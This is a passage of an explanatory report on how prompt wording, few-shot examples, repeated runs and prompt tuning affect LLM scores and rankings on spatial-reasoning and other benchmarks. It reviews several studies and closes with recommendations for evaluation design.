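With examples, GPT-4o's score rose at 12 of the 13 hop counts and stayed the same at the other, for an average gain of just under 3 points. The largest gain was at 100 hops, from 0.07 to 0.15. Since 0.07 is below the guess rate of 0.125, the model must often have failed to give a valid direction there. The examples probably helped mainly by getting it to give one, because 0.15 is still hardly better than guessing.

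### Why did o1 score below the guess rate?

McPheat and colleagues found that many of o1's replies gave no direction, such as "cannot be determined from the given information". These replies were much more common with five examples than with none. The prompt lists the possible relations without including or ruling out this kind of reply. Every DecompSR story contains enough information to answer its question, so the evaluators marked these replies wrong.

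The scores fit this account. A model that guessed on every question would get about 25 of 200 right, usually between 20 and 30. At six hops, o1 got 20 right, which could come from guessing. But at each hop count from seven to ten, it got only about 6 to 8 right, far fewer than guessing would produce.

The scores also give a minimum for how often o1 abstained. If it abstains on a share u of the questions and gets a share q of the others right, then

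accuracy = (1 − u) × q

If the model's answers were correct at least as often as guesses would be (12.5% of the time), its accuracy of 0.04 at seven hops means that it answered at most 32% of the questions and abstained on at least 68%. If its answers were better than guesses, it abstained even more often.

McPheat and colleagues suggest that the examples prime o1 to express uncertainty, while the prompt without examples makes it more likely to commit to an answer. But random guessing in place of abstaining can't explain the whole difference in scores. With examples, o1 scored 0.10 on the six-hop questions. Even if it had abstained on the other 90%, replacing those abstentions with random guesses would raise its score only to about 0.21, well below the 0.40 it scored without examples. With examples, it must therefore have abstained on many questions that it could otherwise have solved, or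 at least narrowed down to a few directions.

It would also be strange for these examples to encourage uncertainty, because all five end in a definite direction. Perhaps the short answers led o1 to reason less, so it more often failed to find the connecting chain and reported that there was none. Comparing reasoning-token counts with and without examples would test this. Without examples, o1 scored 0.39 on ten-hop stories with the sentences in order and 0.10 when they were shuffled, which suggests that it has trouble finding the chain rather than adding up the relations.

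Li saw similar replies from Claude Instant, an older model. With answer-only examples, it often replied that the story gave no unique relation between the two objects. With coordinate examples, it gave this reply much less often, and its accuracy at ten hops rose from 6% to 25%. This suggests that scores depend on whether the examples show how to find the chain, although Claude Instant is a much weaker model than o1.

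McPheat and colleagues did not test o1 with examples that showed working, or with an instruction that every question has an answer and the model must choose a direction. They also used only one set of five examples, whose answers cover three of the eight directions, and a different set might have had a different effect. The result also does not show that examples harm reasoning models in general. With the same five examples, o4-mini scored 0.62 at six hops, although they did not test it without examples.

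### Answer-only and worked examples side by side

Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, present a method called Path-of-Thoughts, in which a model turns the story into a graph and a program then finds the paths that connect the two queried objects. For comparison, they also ran ordinary prompts on StepGame, with 1,000 questions for each hop count they tested. The newest model they tested is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

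One of the ordinary prompts has no examples, another has four examples with only the answers, and a third has the same four with worked answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. GPT-5 appears twice because users can set how much it reasons before answering.

| Model | 3 hops, none | 3 hops, answer-only | 3 hops, worked | 10 hops, none | 10 hops, answer-only | 10 hops, worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
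| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 36.6 | 69.4 | 37.7 | 26.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 41.2 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 37.8 | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| o1-mini | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 44.7 | 45.1 | 69.3 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

On three-hop questions, answer-only examples lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and raised Llama's by 17. GPT-4o led by 44 points without examples, trailed by almost 5 with answer-only examples, and led by 9 with worked examples.

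GPT-4o's accuracy probably dropped with answer-only examples because it stopped reasoning. Without examples, its replies at three hops averaged 197 tokens, enough for several steps of working. The answer-only examples show only a bracketed direction. When the examples included working, its replies averaged 235 tokens and its accuracy recovered completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have kept reasoning whatever the examples looked like, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in Li's tests.

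The GPT-5 results are a more direct check because the same model was tested at two reasoning settings. Worked examples more than doubled its accuracy at ten hops with minimal reasoning, but made almost no difference with medium reasoning. The written working in the examples evidently replaced some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have done before answering.

At three hops, GPT-5 at the medium setting also had little room to improve, so a better set of examples could not have raised its score much. Zhang and colleagues used the original StepGame, whose faulty sentence patterns make some answer keys wrong. Their own method, which used GPT-5 with a logic solver, scored 88 to 89%, so 89% may be about as high as a correct reasoner can get.

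At least two of the four worked examples contain faulty reasoning, although all four final answers are correct. In one, the steps place X to the top right of U, but the answer given is "right". Another compares Z's clock position around one object with E's around a different object, which can't establish how Z and E relate. Llama's accuracy still rose from 24.4% to 60.0% at three hops, so worked examples can help even when some of their steps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test corrected examples.

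Better examples might have helped more. At ten hops, GPT-4o scored 81% with Li's coordinate examples and 40% with these. The second set of questions was harder, because the stories contained irrelevant sentences and some of the answer keys were wrong. But GPT-4o's scores with answer-only examples were nearly the same in the two studies, at 29% and 27%, which suggests that the quality of the worked reasoning in the examples explains a good part of the gap. Researchers often put less effort into baseline prompts than into the new method they are testing, so these scores may not be the best that examples can achieve.

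### Why did examples lower GPT-4o's score in only one study?

Answer-only examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on StepGame from 69% to 37% at three hops, but raised it from 32% to 35% on DecompSR. The two studies differ mainly in GPT-4o's accuracy without examples.

Without examples, GPT-4o apparently wrote a good deal of text on both StepGame and DecompSR, but gained from it only on StepGame. When McPheat and colleagues tested different object names on DecompSR without examples, GPT-4o produced 9.9 million output tokens in no more than 39,000 replies, or at least 250 tokens per reply. With five examples, its replies averaged about 6 tokens for most hop counts.

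The models may have answered before explaining their reasoning. In the DecompSR prompt, the instruction to give the final answer in the form "### Answer:" comes before the story. A model might therefore start with that heading and a direction, then explain it, much as GPT-3.5 put its answer before its reasoning in JSON. The extraction rule might also have missed correct answers at the end of longer replies. Scoring on StepGame was also more generous, because Zhang and colleagues gave credit if the correct direction was among the answers a model gave. The saved replies would show which explanation is right.

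The reasoning models' results also differed between the two benchmarks. The StepGame prompt had little effect on o1-mini's score at three hops and lowered it by about 4 points at ten, whereas o1's score collapsed on DecompSR. The StepGame prompt says the answer "could only be one of" the listed directions, which comes closer to forbidding abstention than DecompSR's list of possible relations. That may be why o1-mini did not abstain in the way o1 did, but the model, the benchmark and the examples also differ.

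### An output limit can change the effect of examples

McPheat and colleagues limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 512 tokens, which is short for a model that writes out its reasoning. With five examples, o4-mini averaged 594 output tokens at two hops and 2,277 at ten, including its hidden reasoning. If Claude had written that much, the limit would have cut off many of its replies before they reached the answer.

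Answer-only examples encourage short replies, which are less likely to be cut off by a limit on reply length. Without examples, Claude might write longer replies and lose marks when they were cut off. The examples would then appear to improve its spatial reasoning when they had only shortened its replies. McPheat and colleagues did not test Claude without examples, so this effect did not distort their comparison of zero and five examples.

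The 512-token limit may still have affected DecompSR's comparison of Claude with other models. With five examples at three hops, Claude scored 0.53 on DecompSR and GPT-4o scored 0.35, a lead of 18 points. On StepGame, where Zhang and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, Claude led by 35 points with answer-only examples. At ten hops, the two models were nearly tied on DecompSR, but Claude led by 14 points on StepGame. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the limit lowered Claude's scores on DecompSR. Counting the replies that stopped at exactly 512 tokens would show whether it did.

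## When is a gap between two models larger than the effect of the prompt?

A gap between two models is larger than the effect of the prompt if it would remain with most other reasonable prompts. A test with one prompt can't show this, no matter how many questions it has or how often the evaluator runs it. If each model's score typically moves by 5 points from prompt to prompt, independently of the other's, even a 13-point gap on one shared prompt could be due to that prompt. The effect is often smaller than 5 points, and on some tests the ranking hardly changes when the wording does. Most of the evidence comes from non-synthetic tasks.

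### How much do rankings change with the wording?

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected about 6.5 million answers, covering 20 models and 39 tasks in total. Sixteen were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards. The other four were OpenAI models, which they tested separately on a smaller scale. For two of the three benchmarks, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the instructions and removed versions that changed the task, leaving about 175 to 240 wordings per task. For the third, they used 7 to 12 human-written wordings per task.

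They ranked the models under each wording and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W. For m wordings and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose one wording ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, and their squared differences from the average of 4 add up to 6, so W is 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75. When there are many wordings, W nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings.

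| Benchmark | Tasks | Range of W |
|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY (simple word tasks) | 10 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

The tasks closest to spatial relation questions are in BIG-bench Hard. In "navigate" (W = 0.84), the model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. In "logical deduction" (W between 0.74 and 0.82), it works out the order of several objects from clues. Model rankings on such tasks mostly agreed across prompt wordings, but not well enough to determine which of two models with similar scores is better from one wording alone.

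Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Each score comes from 100 questions, so models a few points apart could swap places by chance unless every wording got the same questions. Accepting only exact string matches on the BIG-bench tasks may also have added to the disagreement. Hua and colleagues later found that rankings on several benchmarks agreed much more closely when a model judged the answers.

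Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings. It takes the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. For the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two wordings with a negative τ, which means most pairs of models changed order. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. But 175 wordings make more than 15,000 pairs, so the worst pair is a poor guide to how much the ranking would change between two arbitrary wordings.

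In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found much steadier rankings with 23 newer models. They reworded the questions and passages rather than the instructions, once with synonyms and once by changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Their benchmarks included SQuAD, which has questions to be answered from Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA, which has open questions about medical cases.

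| Benchmark | Questions | τ with synonyms | τ with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Twenty-three models make 253 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.98 means two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means about 16 did.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. However, SQuAD and AMEGA also have far fewer questions than MMLU, and many of the models were nearly tied. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words. The four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind on the answer-similarity score, which gives the same ranks.

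The MMLU result shows that a large drop in accuracy can leave a ranking intact. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average. The 20 models that had scored above 55% lost an average of 8.7 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, so the gaps between them hardly changed. Some of the loss came from bad synonyms. In one question, the correct option, Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities".

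Harsher edits to the prompt make model rankings less stable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, padding, extra context and paraphrases to questions from mostly non-synthetic benchmarks. A single type of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between near-equal models counts as a change, so the correlations are more informative. Without demonstrations, putting five quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt gave a Spearman correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original ranking, while splitting words or adding spaces gave 0.87 to 0.91. With demonstrations, the correlations rose to 0.73 for the quotation marks and line breaks and about 0.95 for the split words and added spaces.

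The edits that lowered scores most differed between models. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points, averaged over six benchmarks, but lowered GPT-5's by less than 1 point. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by up to 5.7 points and every other model's by at most 1.2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to prompt edits than usual.

### What a shared prompt cancels

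Two prompt edits from Mizrahi and colleagues' side test of OpenAI models show the difference between an effect that models share and an interaction. The researchers picked both edits as examples of large effects. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each edit.

| Edit to the instruction | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Create a word that excludes the letter…" becomes "Create a term…" | 54 → 4 | 96 → 58 | 81 → 42 |
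| "Which word rhymes with…" becomes "What word rhymes with…" | 73 → 82 | 60 → 15 | – |

Replacing "word" with "term" lowered the scores of text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by nearly 40 points each, but the gap between them only went from 15 points to 16, so an evaluator could have used either instruction to compare them. The gap can also change a lot even when both models get the same prompt. Replacing "which" with "what" raised one model's score and lowered the other's, which widened the gap from 13 points to 67.

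*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats each score as a sum of separate effects and estimates how much each one varies. The table lists the main effects except temperature, with spatial examples added.

| Source of variation | Example | What averages it out | Does it cancel when two models share questions and prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
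| Questions | Ten-hop stories are harder than two-hop stories | More questions | Yes |
| Prompts | A vague instruction hurts every model equally | More prompts | Yes |
| Questions and models | One model has particular trouble with diagonals | More questions | No |
| Prompts and models | Answer-only examples stop one model from reasoning | More prompts | No |
| Repeated runs | The same model answers the same prompt differently | More runs, questions or prompts | No |

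Suppose two models answer the same N questions with the same V prompts, R times each. If their separate effects are independent and vary equally, Messing's model implies that

variance of the gap = 2 × [q/N + p/V + e/(N × V) + r/(N × V × R)]

Here q is the variance of the question-by-model effect, p is the variance of the model-by-prompt interaction, e is the variance of effects specific to one combination of question, prompt and model, and r is the variance between runs. Adding questions shrinks every term except p/V, while adding runs shrinks only the term containing r.

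Suppose the interaction between model and prompt has a standard deviation of 0.05 per model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With one shared prompt, it gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05²), or about 0.071. Averaging over ten prompts reduces this to 0.071/√10, or about 0.022. About 95% of the time, the interaction would shift the gap by less than 0.14 with one prompt and less than 0.044 with ten.

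These numbers are invented for illustration. If the models used different prompts, the effect of each prompt on models in general would no longer cancel. If that effect also had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the gap would rise from 0.071 to 0.10.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts at random. An evaluator who tried ten prompts on two equally good models, and reported only the prompt that most favoured one of them, would find that model ahead by about 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.11 on average. The calculation also assumes that each model's interaction with a prompt is independent of the other's, but two models from the same family may well react to a prompt in similar ways. Finally, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 would almost never produce a swing as large as the 35-point reversal between o1 and GPT-4o on DecompSR.

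### How large is the interaction in practice?

Messing estimated the interaction between model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a non-synthetic test in which models carry out tasks on a computer through typed commands. A harness is the software that supplies the system prompt and tools and feeds results back to the model, so changing it affects more than the wording of an instruction. In data covering 17 models, 89 tasks and six harnesses, the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

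The gap between two models on one shared harness would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points, before counting any other source of error. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Neighbouring models are the hardest to tell apart, so models far apart in the table may still differ clearly.

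The same kind of analysis found much less prompt sensitivity on MMLU. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. The prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of an average over 200 questions and four prompts, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

Messing also wrote a fifth prompt that mistakenly left out the request for a letter as the answer, and many replies to it ran on until they hit the output limit. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. A single faulty answer request could therefore make a stable comparison look unstable, and an evaluator who used only that prompt could not tell.

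### Why do some studies blame half the variance on the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to the prompt for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, collect a model's answers to every question under every edit, and split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question

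Suppose a model gets one question right under all four prompts, one under two of them, and one under none. The three questions' average scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of these averages is 0.167. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.25 and 0, and their average is 0.083. The total variance is 0.25, and the within-question part, which is a third of it, counts as the prompt's share.

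That share describes individual answers, and changes in them can cancel out in a benchmark score, as they did in Sadrieh's data. If two prompts both score 50%, and each question is answered correctly under exactly one of them, the prompt's share is 100% but the prompt spread is zero. This is the main reason the share can be so much higher than Messing's 2.7%, which describes a score averaged over many questions. The edits also differ, since Brittlebench's typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error by default, whereas Messing used only prompts a careful evaluator might have written.

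Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their calculation counts any variation between runs of the same prompt as an effect of the prompt. They therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on that effect.

Run noise can be a large part of the total variance. In *Brittlebench*, more than half of the variance on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, falls within questions. *Brittlebench* suggests that models have reached similar levels of ability there and so differ mainly in robustness. But a model that guessed at random among four options would show the same pattern, because its answers would change from prompt to prompt and no question would be consistently easy. For small models on a test this hard, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

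*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in output quality, the choice of model 41%, and repeated sampling from the same model 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4%, 51% and 34%, so a comparison of prompts run once each would mostly reflect sampling noise. These percentages shouldn't be applied to reasoning tests, but they show how much the relative effects of model and prompt can depend on what the researcher measures.

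### What repeated runs can and can't show

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, measured run-to-run variation on two sets of questions about compass directions. The first has 100 simple questions, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. The second is the set of 5,760 generated questions about travellers, lakes and roads described earlier. They ran most models 30 times on each set.

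They recommend reporting a prediction interval, which estimates where the average would fall if someone repeated the whole experiment. For n runs now and n′ runs in the future, it is

mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

where s is the standard deviation of the run scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs now, three later and s = 0.01, t is 4.30, so the interval is ±4.30 × 0.01 × √(2/3), or about ±0.035. It is this wide mainly because three runs give a very rough estimate of s. With ten runs each time and the same s, it would be about ±0.010.

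In most of the tests, the interval was much narrower. With temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, three runs were usually enough to make the whole interval at most 0.01 wide, which requires an s of about 0.0014 or less. The large set generally needed fewer runs than the small one because random changes in individual answers average out over more questions.

Repeating a prompt gives no information about other prompts. If a model misreads the ambiguous road questions in the same way on every run, its score on them will be zero each time, so s and the width of the prediction interval will also be zero, even though a clearer wording might raise the score substantially. Blackwell and colleagues say they did not study the effect of prompt engineering or linguistic variation.

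Sampling settings can also change the average score. On the large set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.55 with default settings and 0.59 with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. This difference is larger than most of the intervals would allow for, and it would change the measured gap between two models if evaluators tested them with different settings.

The provider made a smaller difference. Blackwell and colleagues ran nominally the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the small set 90 times through Microsoft's Azure service and 90 times through OpenAI's own. The average score was 0.833 on Azure and 0.840 on OpenAI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The test statistic implies that single runs varied by about 0.02, so one run on each service would not have revealed the difference. At less than one question in 100, it matters for reproducing an exact score but rarely for comparing two models.

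### When models take many steps

Run-to-run variation is larger when a system makes many model calls for each answer. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies, all using GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models on six tasks, with 30 runs each. The strategies ranged from direct answers to tree searches. Most of the tasks are not synthetic.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia pages, one leading strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each would have ranked them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. In the model comparison, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs.

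Averaging a few runs would mostly solve this. If the gap between single runs is normally distributed, a 77% chance that the better strategy scores higher means the average gap is 0.74 standard deviations. Averaging five runs per strategy divides the standard deviation by √5, so the better strategy then scores higher about 95% of the time. But the result still applies to only one set of prompts.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the strategies' scores any steadier. Blackwell and colleagues found that temperature 0 with a fixed seed reduced variation for most models, but their prompts asked for a single direction. A small numerical difference on the provider's computers may be too weak to change a one-word answer but strong enough to change one word of a long solution, after which the rest can change too. Potatmitis and colleagues also improved the prompts and the rules for reading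 answers. Average scores rose, but the intervals around them stayed about as wide, so better prompts do not remove the need for repeated runs.

The variance breakdown attributes only 1.2% to repeats for strategies and 0.6% for models. These figures cover only differences in overall score between runs. If a model gets one question right in the first run and a different one right in the second, that change is counted in the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the total. The remainder therefore probably contains a good deal of run-to-run noise.

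### How many questions does a comparison need?

The formula used earlier for GSM-Symbolic gives a standard error of 0.11 for an accuracy of 0.5 on 20 questions, 0.05 on 100, 0.035 on 200 and 0.016 on 1,000.

Li and colleagues saw StepGame accuracy fall steadily with the hop count only in their largest test, and sampling error helps explain why. At an accuracy of 0.3, the gap between the scores at two neighbouring hop counts has a standard error of 0.12 with 30 questions per hop count, 0.065 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. Only the largest test could therefore reliably show a drop of a few points.

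GPT-4, given answer-only examples, scored 25% at six hops and 40% at seven. Each hop count had only 20 questions, so the difference is three questions, too few to conclude that seven hops are easier.

Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from the interaction between model and prompt. The table combines the two kinds of error for two models that each have an accuracy of about 0.5, using the illustrative interaction of 0.05 per model. It assumes that each model answers its own random set of questions, and that this set is the same for every prompt.

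| Prompts | Questions | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

With only one prompt, increasing the number of questions per hop count from 1,000 to StepGame's full 10,000 adds almost no precision. Evaluators may be tempted to add questions anyway, because a generator can easily produce any number of them.

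A large test with one configuration can be more misleading than a small one. Messing ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, but used language models as the judges. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 it contained the target in only 78% of cases. The additional comparisons had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt, rather than around the target.

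When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions cancels and the gap becomes more precise. Let b be the share of questions that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N)

Suppose that on 200 shared questions, only the first model is right on 15% (b = 0.15) and only the second is right on 5% (c = 0.05). The gap is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.031, compared with about 0.05 if the models answered separate sets of 200 questions at an accuracy of 0.5. The gap is 3.2 standard errors, so the first model is almost certainly better with this prompt. Adding the illustrative interaction between model and prompt raises the standard error to 0.077. The gap is then 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to show that the first model is better in general. If the gap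 still averaged 0.10 over ten prompts with the same 200 questions, the standard error would be at most about 0.038, and the gap would be at least 2.6 standard errors.

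## How should evaluators set and report prompts when comparing models?

Evaluators who want to know which of two models is generally better at a task should spread the questions over several reasonable prompts and give both models the same prompt for each question. If they want to measure each model's best performance, they should tune a prompt for each one, with equal effort and on questions that don't count towards the final score. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from non-synthetic tests, but a synthetic benchmark's question generator makes several of them easier to use.

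### Four designs

The table compares four ways of setting prompts. The call counts are for one model, 200 test questions and ten candidate prompts. The count for the tuned design includes trying all ten prompts on 100 separate questions.

| Design | Question it answers | Calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Which model does better with this prompt? | 200 | The result may not hold for any other prompt |
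| Best prompt found for each model | Which model does better after this much tuning? | 1,200 | The result depends on how the evaluator searched |
| Average over ten prompts | Which model does better across prompts like these? | 2,000 | It costs ten times as much as one prompt |
| Prompt features drawn at random for each question | The same as for the average | 200 | It says little about any single prompt |

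One shared prompt is the right choice for a company that has already settled on its prompt. It also lets evaluators compare their results with published scores, if they use the benchmark's official prompt. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), which tests models on spatial questions about images, reports each set of results in two tables, one using a standardized prompt for every benchmark and the other using each benchmark's own prompt.

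*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends always scoring every model's replies by the same criteria, but says that whether the models should share a prompt depends on the goal of the evaluation. A prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

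The network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that announced the draft in January 2026, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

### Should evaluators judge models at their best?

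Evaluators have the strongest reason to tune prompts when they want to know whether a model could do something dangerous. A skilled attacker will try more than one prompt, so a test that uses only one may miss the danger. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques matched the gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A business choosing a model for one application has a similar reason to tune, since it will probably tune the prompt before using the model anyway. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends tuning as a standard step in such comparisons because tuning changed the model rankings in its tests. However, it used only two tuning methods, never repeated a prompt search, and included no recent reasoning models.

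In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tried tuned prompts in HELM, Stanford's suite of standard tests. They ran six models on seven non-synthetic benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's usual zero-shot prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. The second put the same instruction in a different layout, and the third added a request to reason step by step.

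Software wrote the other two kinds. One program had the model solve training questions and kept some of its successful solutions as demonstrations. It then tried 16 random sets of up to three demonstrations and used the set that scored highest on separate validation questions. The other program also had a language model propose new instructions, and used the results of each trial to choose what to try next.

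| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5 |
| Same instruction, new layout | 61.4 |
| Step-by-step request | 66.2 |
| Automatically tuned prompts | 66.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came from asking the model to reason, which an evaluator can do in one sentence. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with HELM's prompt. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%. o3 Mini is a reasoning model and reasons without being prompted to, so HELM's original prompt had put Claude at a disadvantage.

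Aali and colleagues also report that the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini's 0.8-point lead over Claude became a 2.2-point deficit, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The tuning software never saw the test questions, but the researchers used scores on those questions to pick the best of five prompts for each model, so the best scores still partly reflect luck.

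Newer models also respond differently to prompt tuning. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested eight models on chess puzzles, with 141 tuning runs and 24 untuned tests, for about $800. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points with tuning and overtook two other models, Luna and Muse. The best tuning method varied from model to model, so using only one method would have favoured the models it suited.

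The choice of method mattered less in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which compared six prompt-optimization methods on five models and seven mostly non-synthetic benchmarks. Average gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points, with the largest from the paper's own method. The five models ranked in the same order under all six methods, but Gemma-4-31B's lead over Qwen-3.5-27B varied from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

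On a reasoning benchmark, a tuned prompt can also supply part of the reasoning. Li, Hogg and Cohn's coordinate prompt gave GPT-4 a complete method for solving StepGame questions. GPT-4's score with that prompt shows how well it can follow the method, whereas a plain instruction tests whether it can find one itself. Either may be worth measuring, but evaluators should not compare one model's score when given a method with another's score on a plain instruction.

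### Separate questions and an equal search budget

Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and chance shifts each one's score on the tuning questions with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring prompt will appear about 4.6 points better than it is. That advantage disappears on new questions, so the evaluator should report only the score on the new questions.

Suppose that the prompts really differ in quality, again with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the evaluator can identify the best one perfectly. The best of ten prompts will be about 4.6 points above average, and the best of 40 about 6.5. If the evaluator tries ten prompts on one model and 40 on the other, the second model gains an advantage of almost 2 points. Testing on new questions can't remove this advantage because the prompt chosen from 40 really is better, so evaluators also have to try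 the same number of prompts on each model.

An equal budget should give each model the same starting prompt and the same number of candidate prompts, tuning questions and calls. If people write the candidates, the budget should also include their time. An evaluator who has worked with one model for a year and the other for a day will probably write better prompts for the first, even if each model gets ten tries.

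The International Network recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts: 2 to 5 questions for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It calls testing on the tuning questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are a rule of thumb for benchmarks with a limited supply of questions. An evaluator with a question generator can produce as many tuning questions as needed and still keep a large final test.

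But new questions still resemble the tuning questions if they are made from the same sentence patterns. A tuned instruction might explain that "at six o'clock" means below, which would help only with patterns that use clock positions. Evaluators could test whether the prompt also helps with unfamiliar sentences by keeping some patterns out of the tuning questions.

A small tuning set can produce a bad prompt. For MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, so a validation score near 65% had a standard error of about 8 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the final test with the prompt that one tuning program chose, compared with 64.7% with HELM's usual prompt and 68.5% with the simple request to reason.

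### A different prompt for every question

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, propose changing the prompt from question to question within a single test. The method has four steps:

1. List the features that could vary. They used the demonstrations, the task description, the prompt format and the option labels.
2. For each question, draw a setting of every feature at random.
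3. Run the whole benchmark this way and record the score.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the scores.

A fixed prompt that suits a model makes it more likely to answer many questions correctly. If prompt settings are chosen at random for each question, some will suit the model and others won't, so their effects partly cancel within a single run. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, had already built in this kind of sampling, using a generator that draws from a set of reworded instructions.

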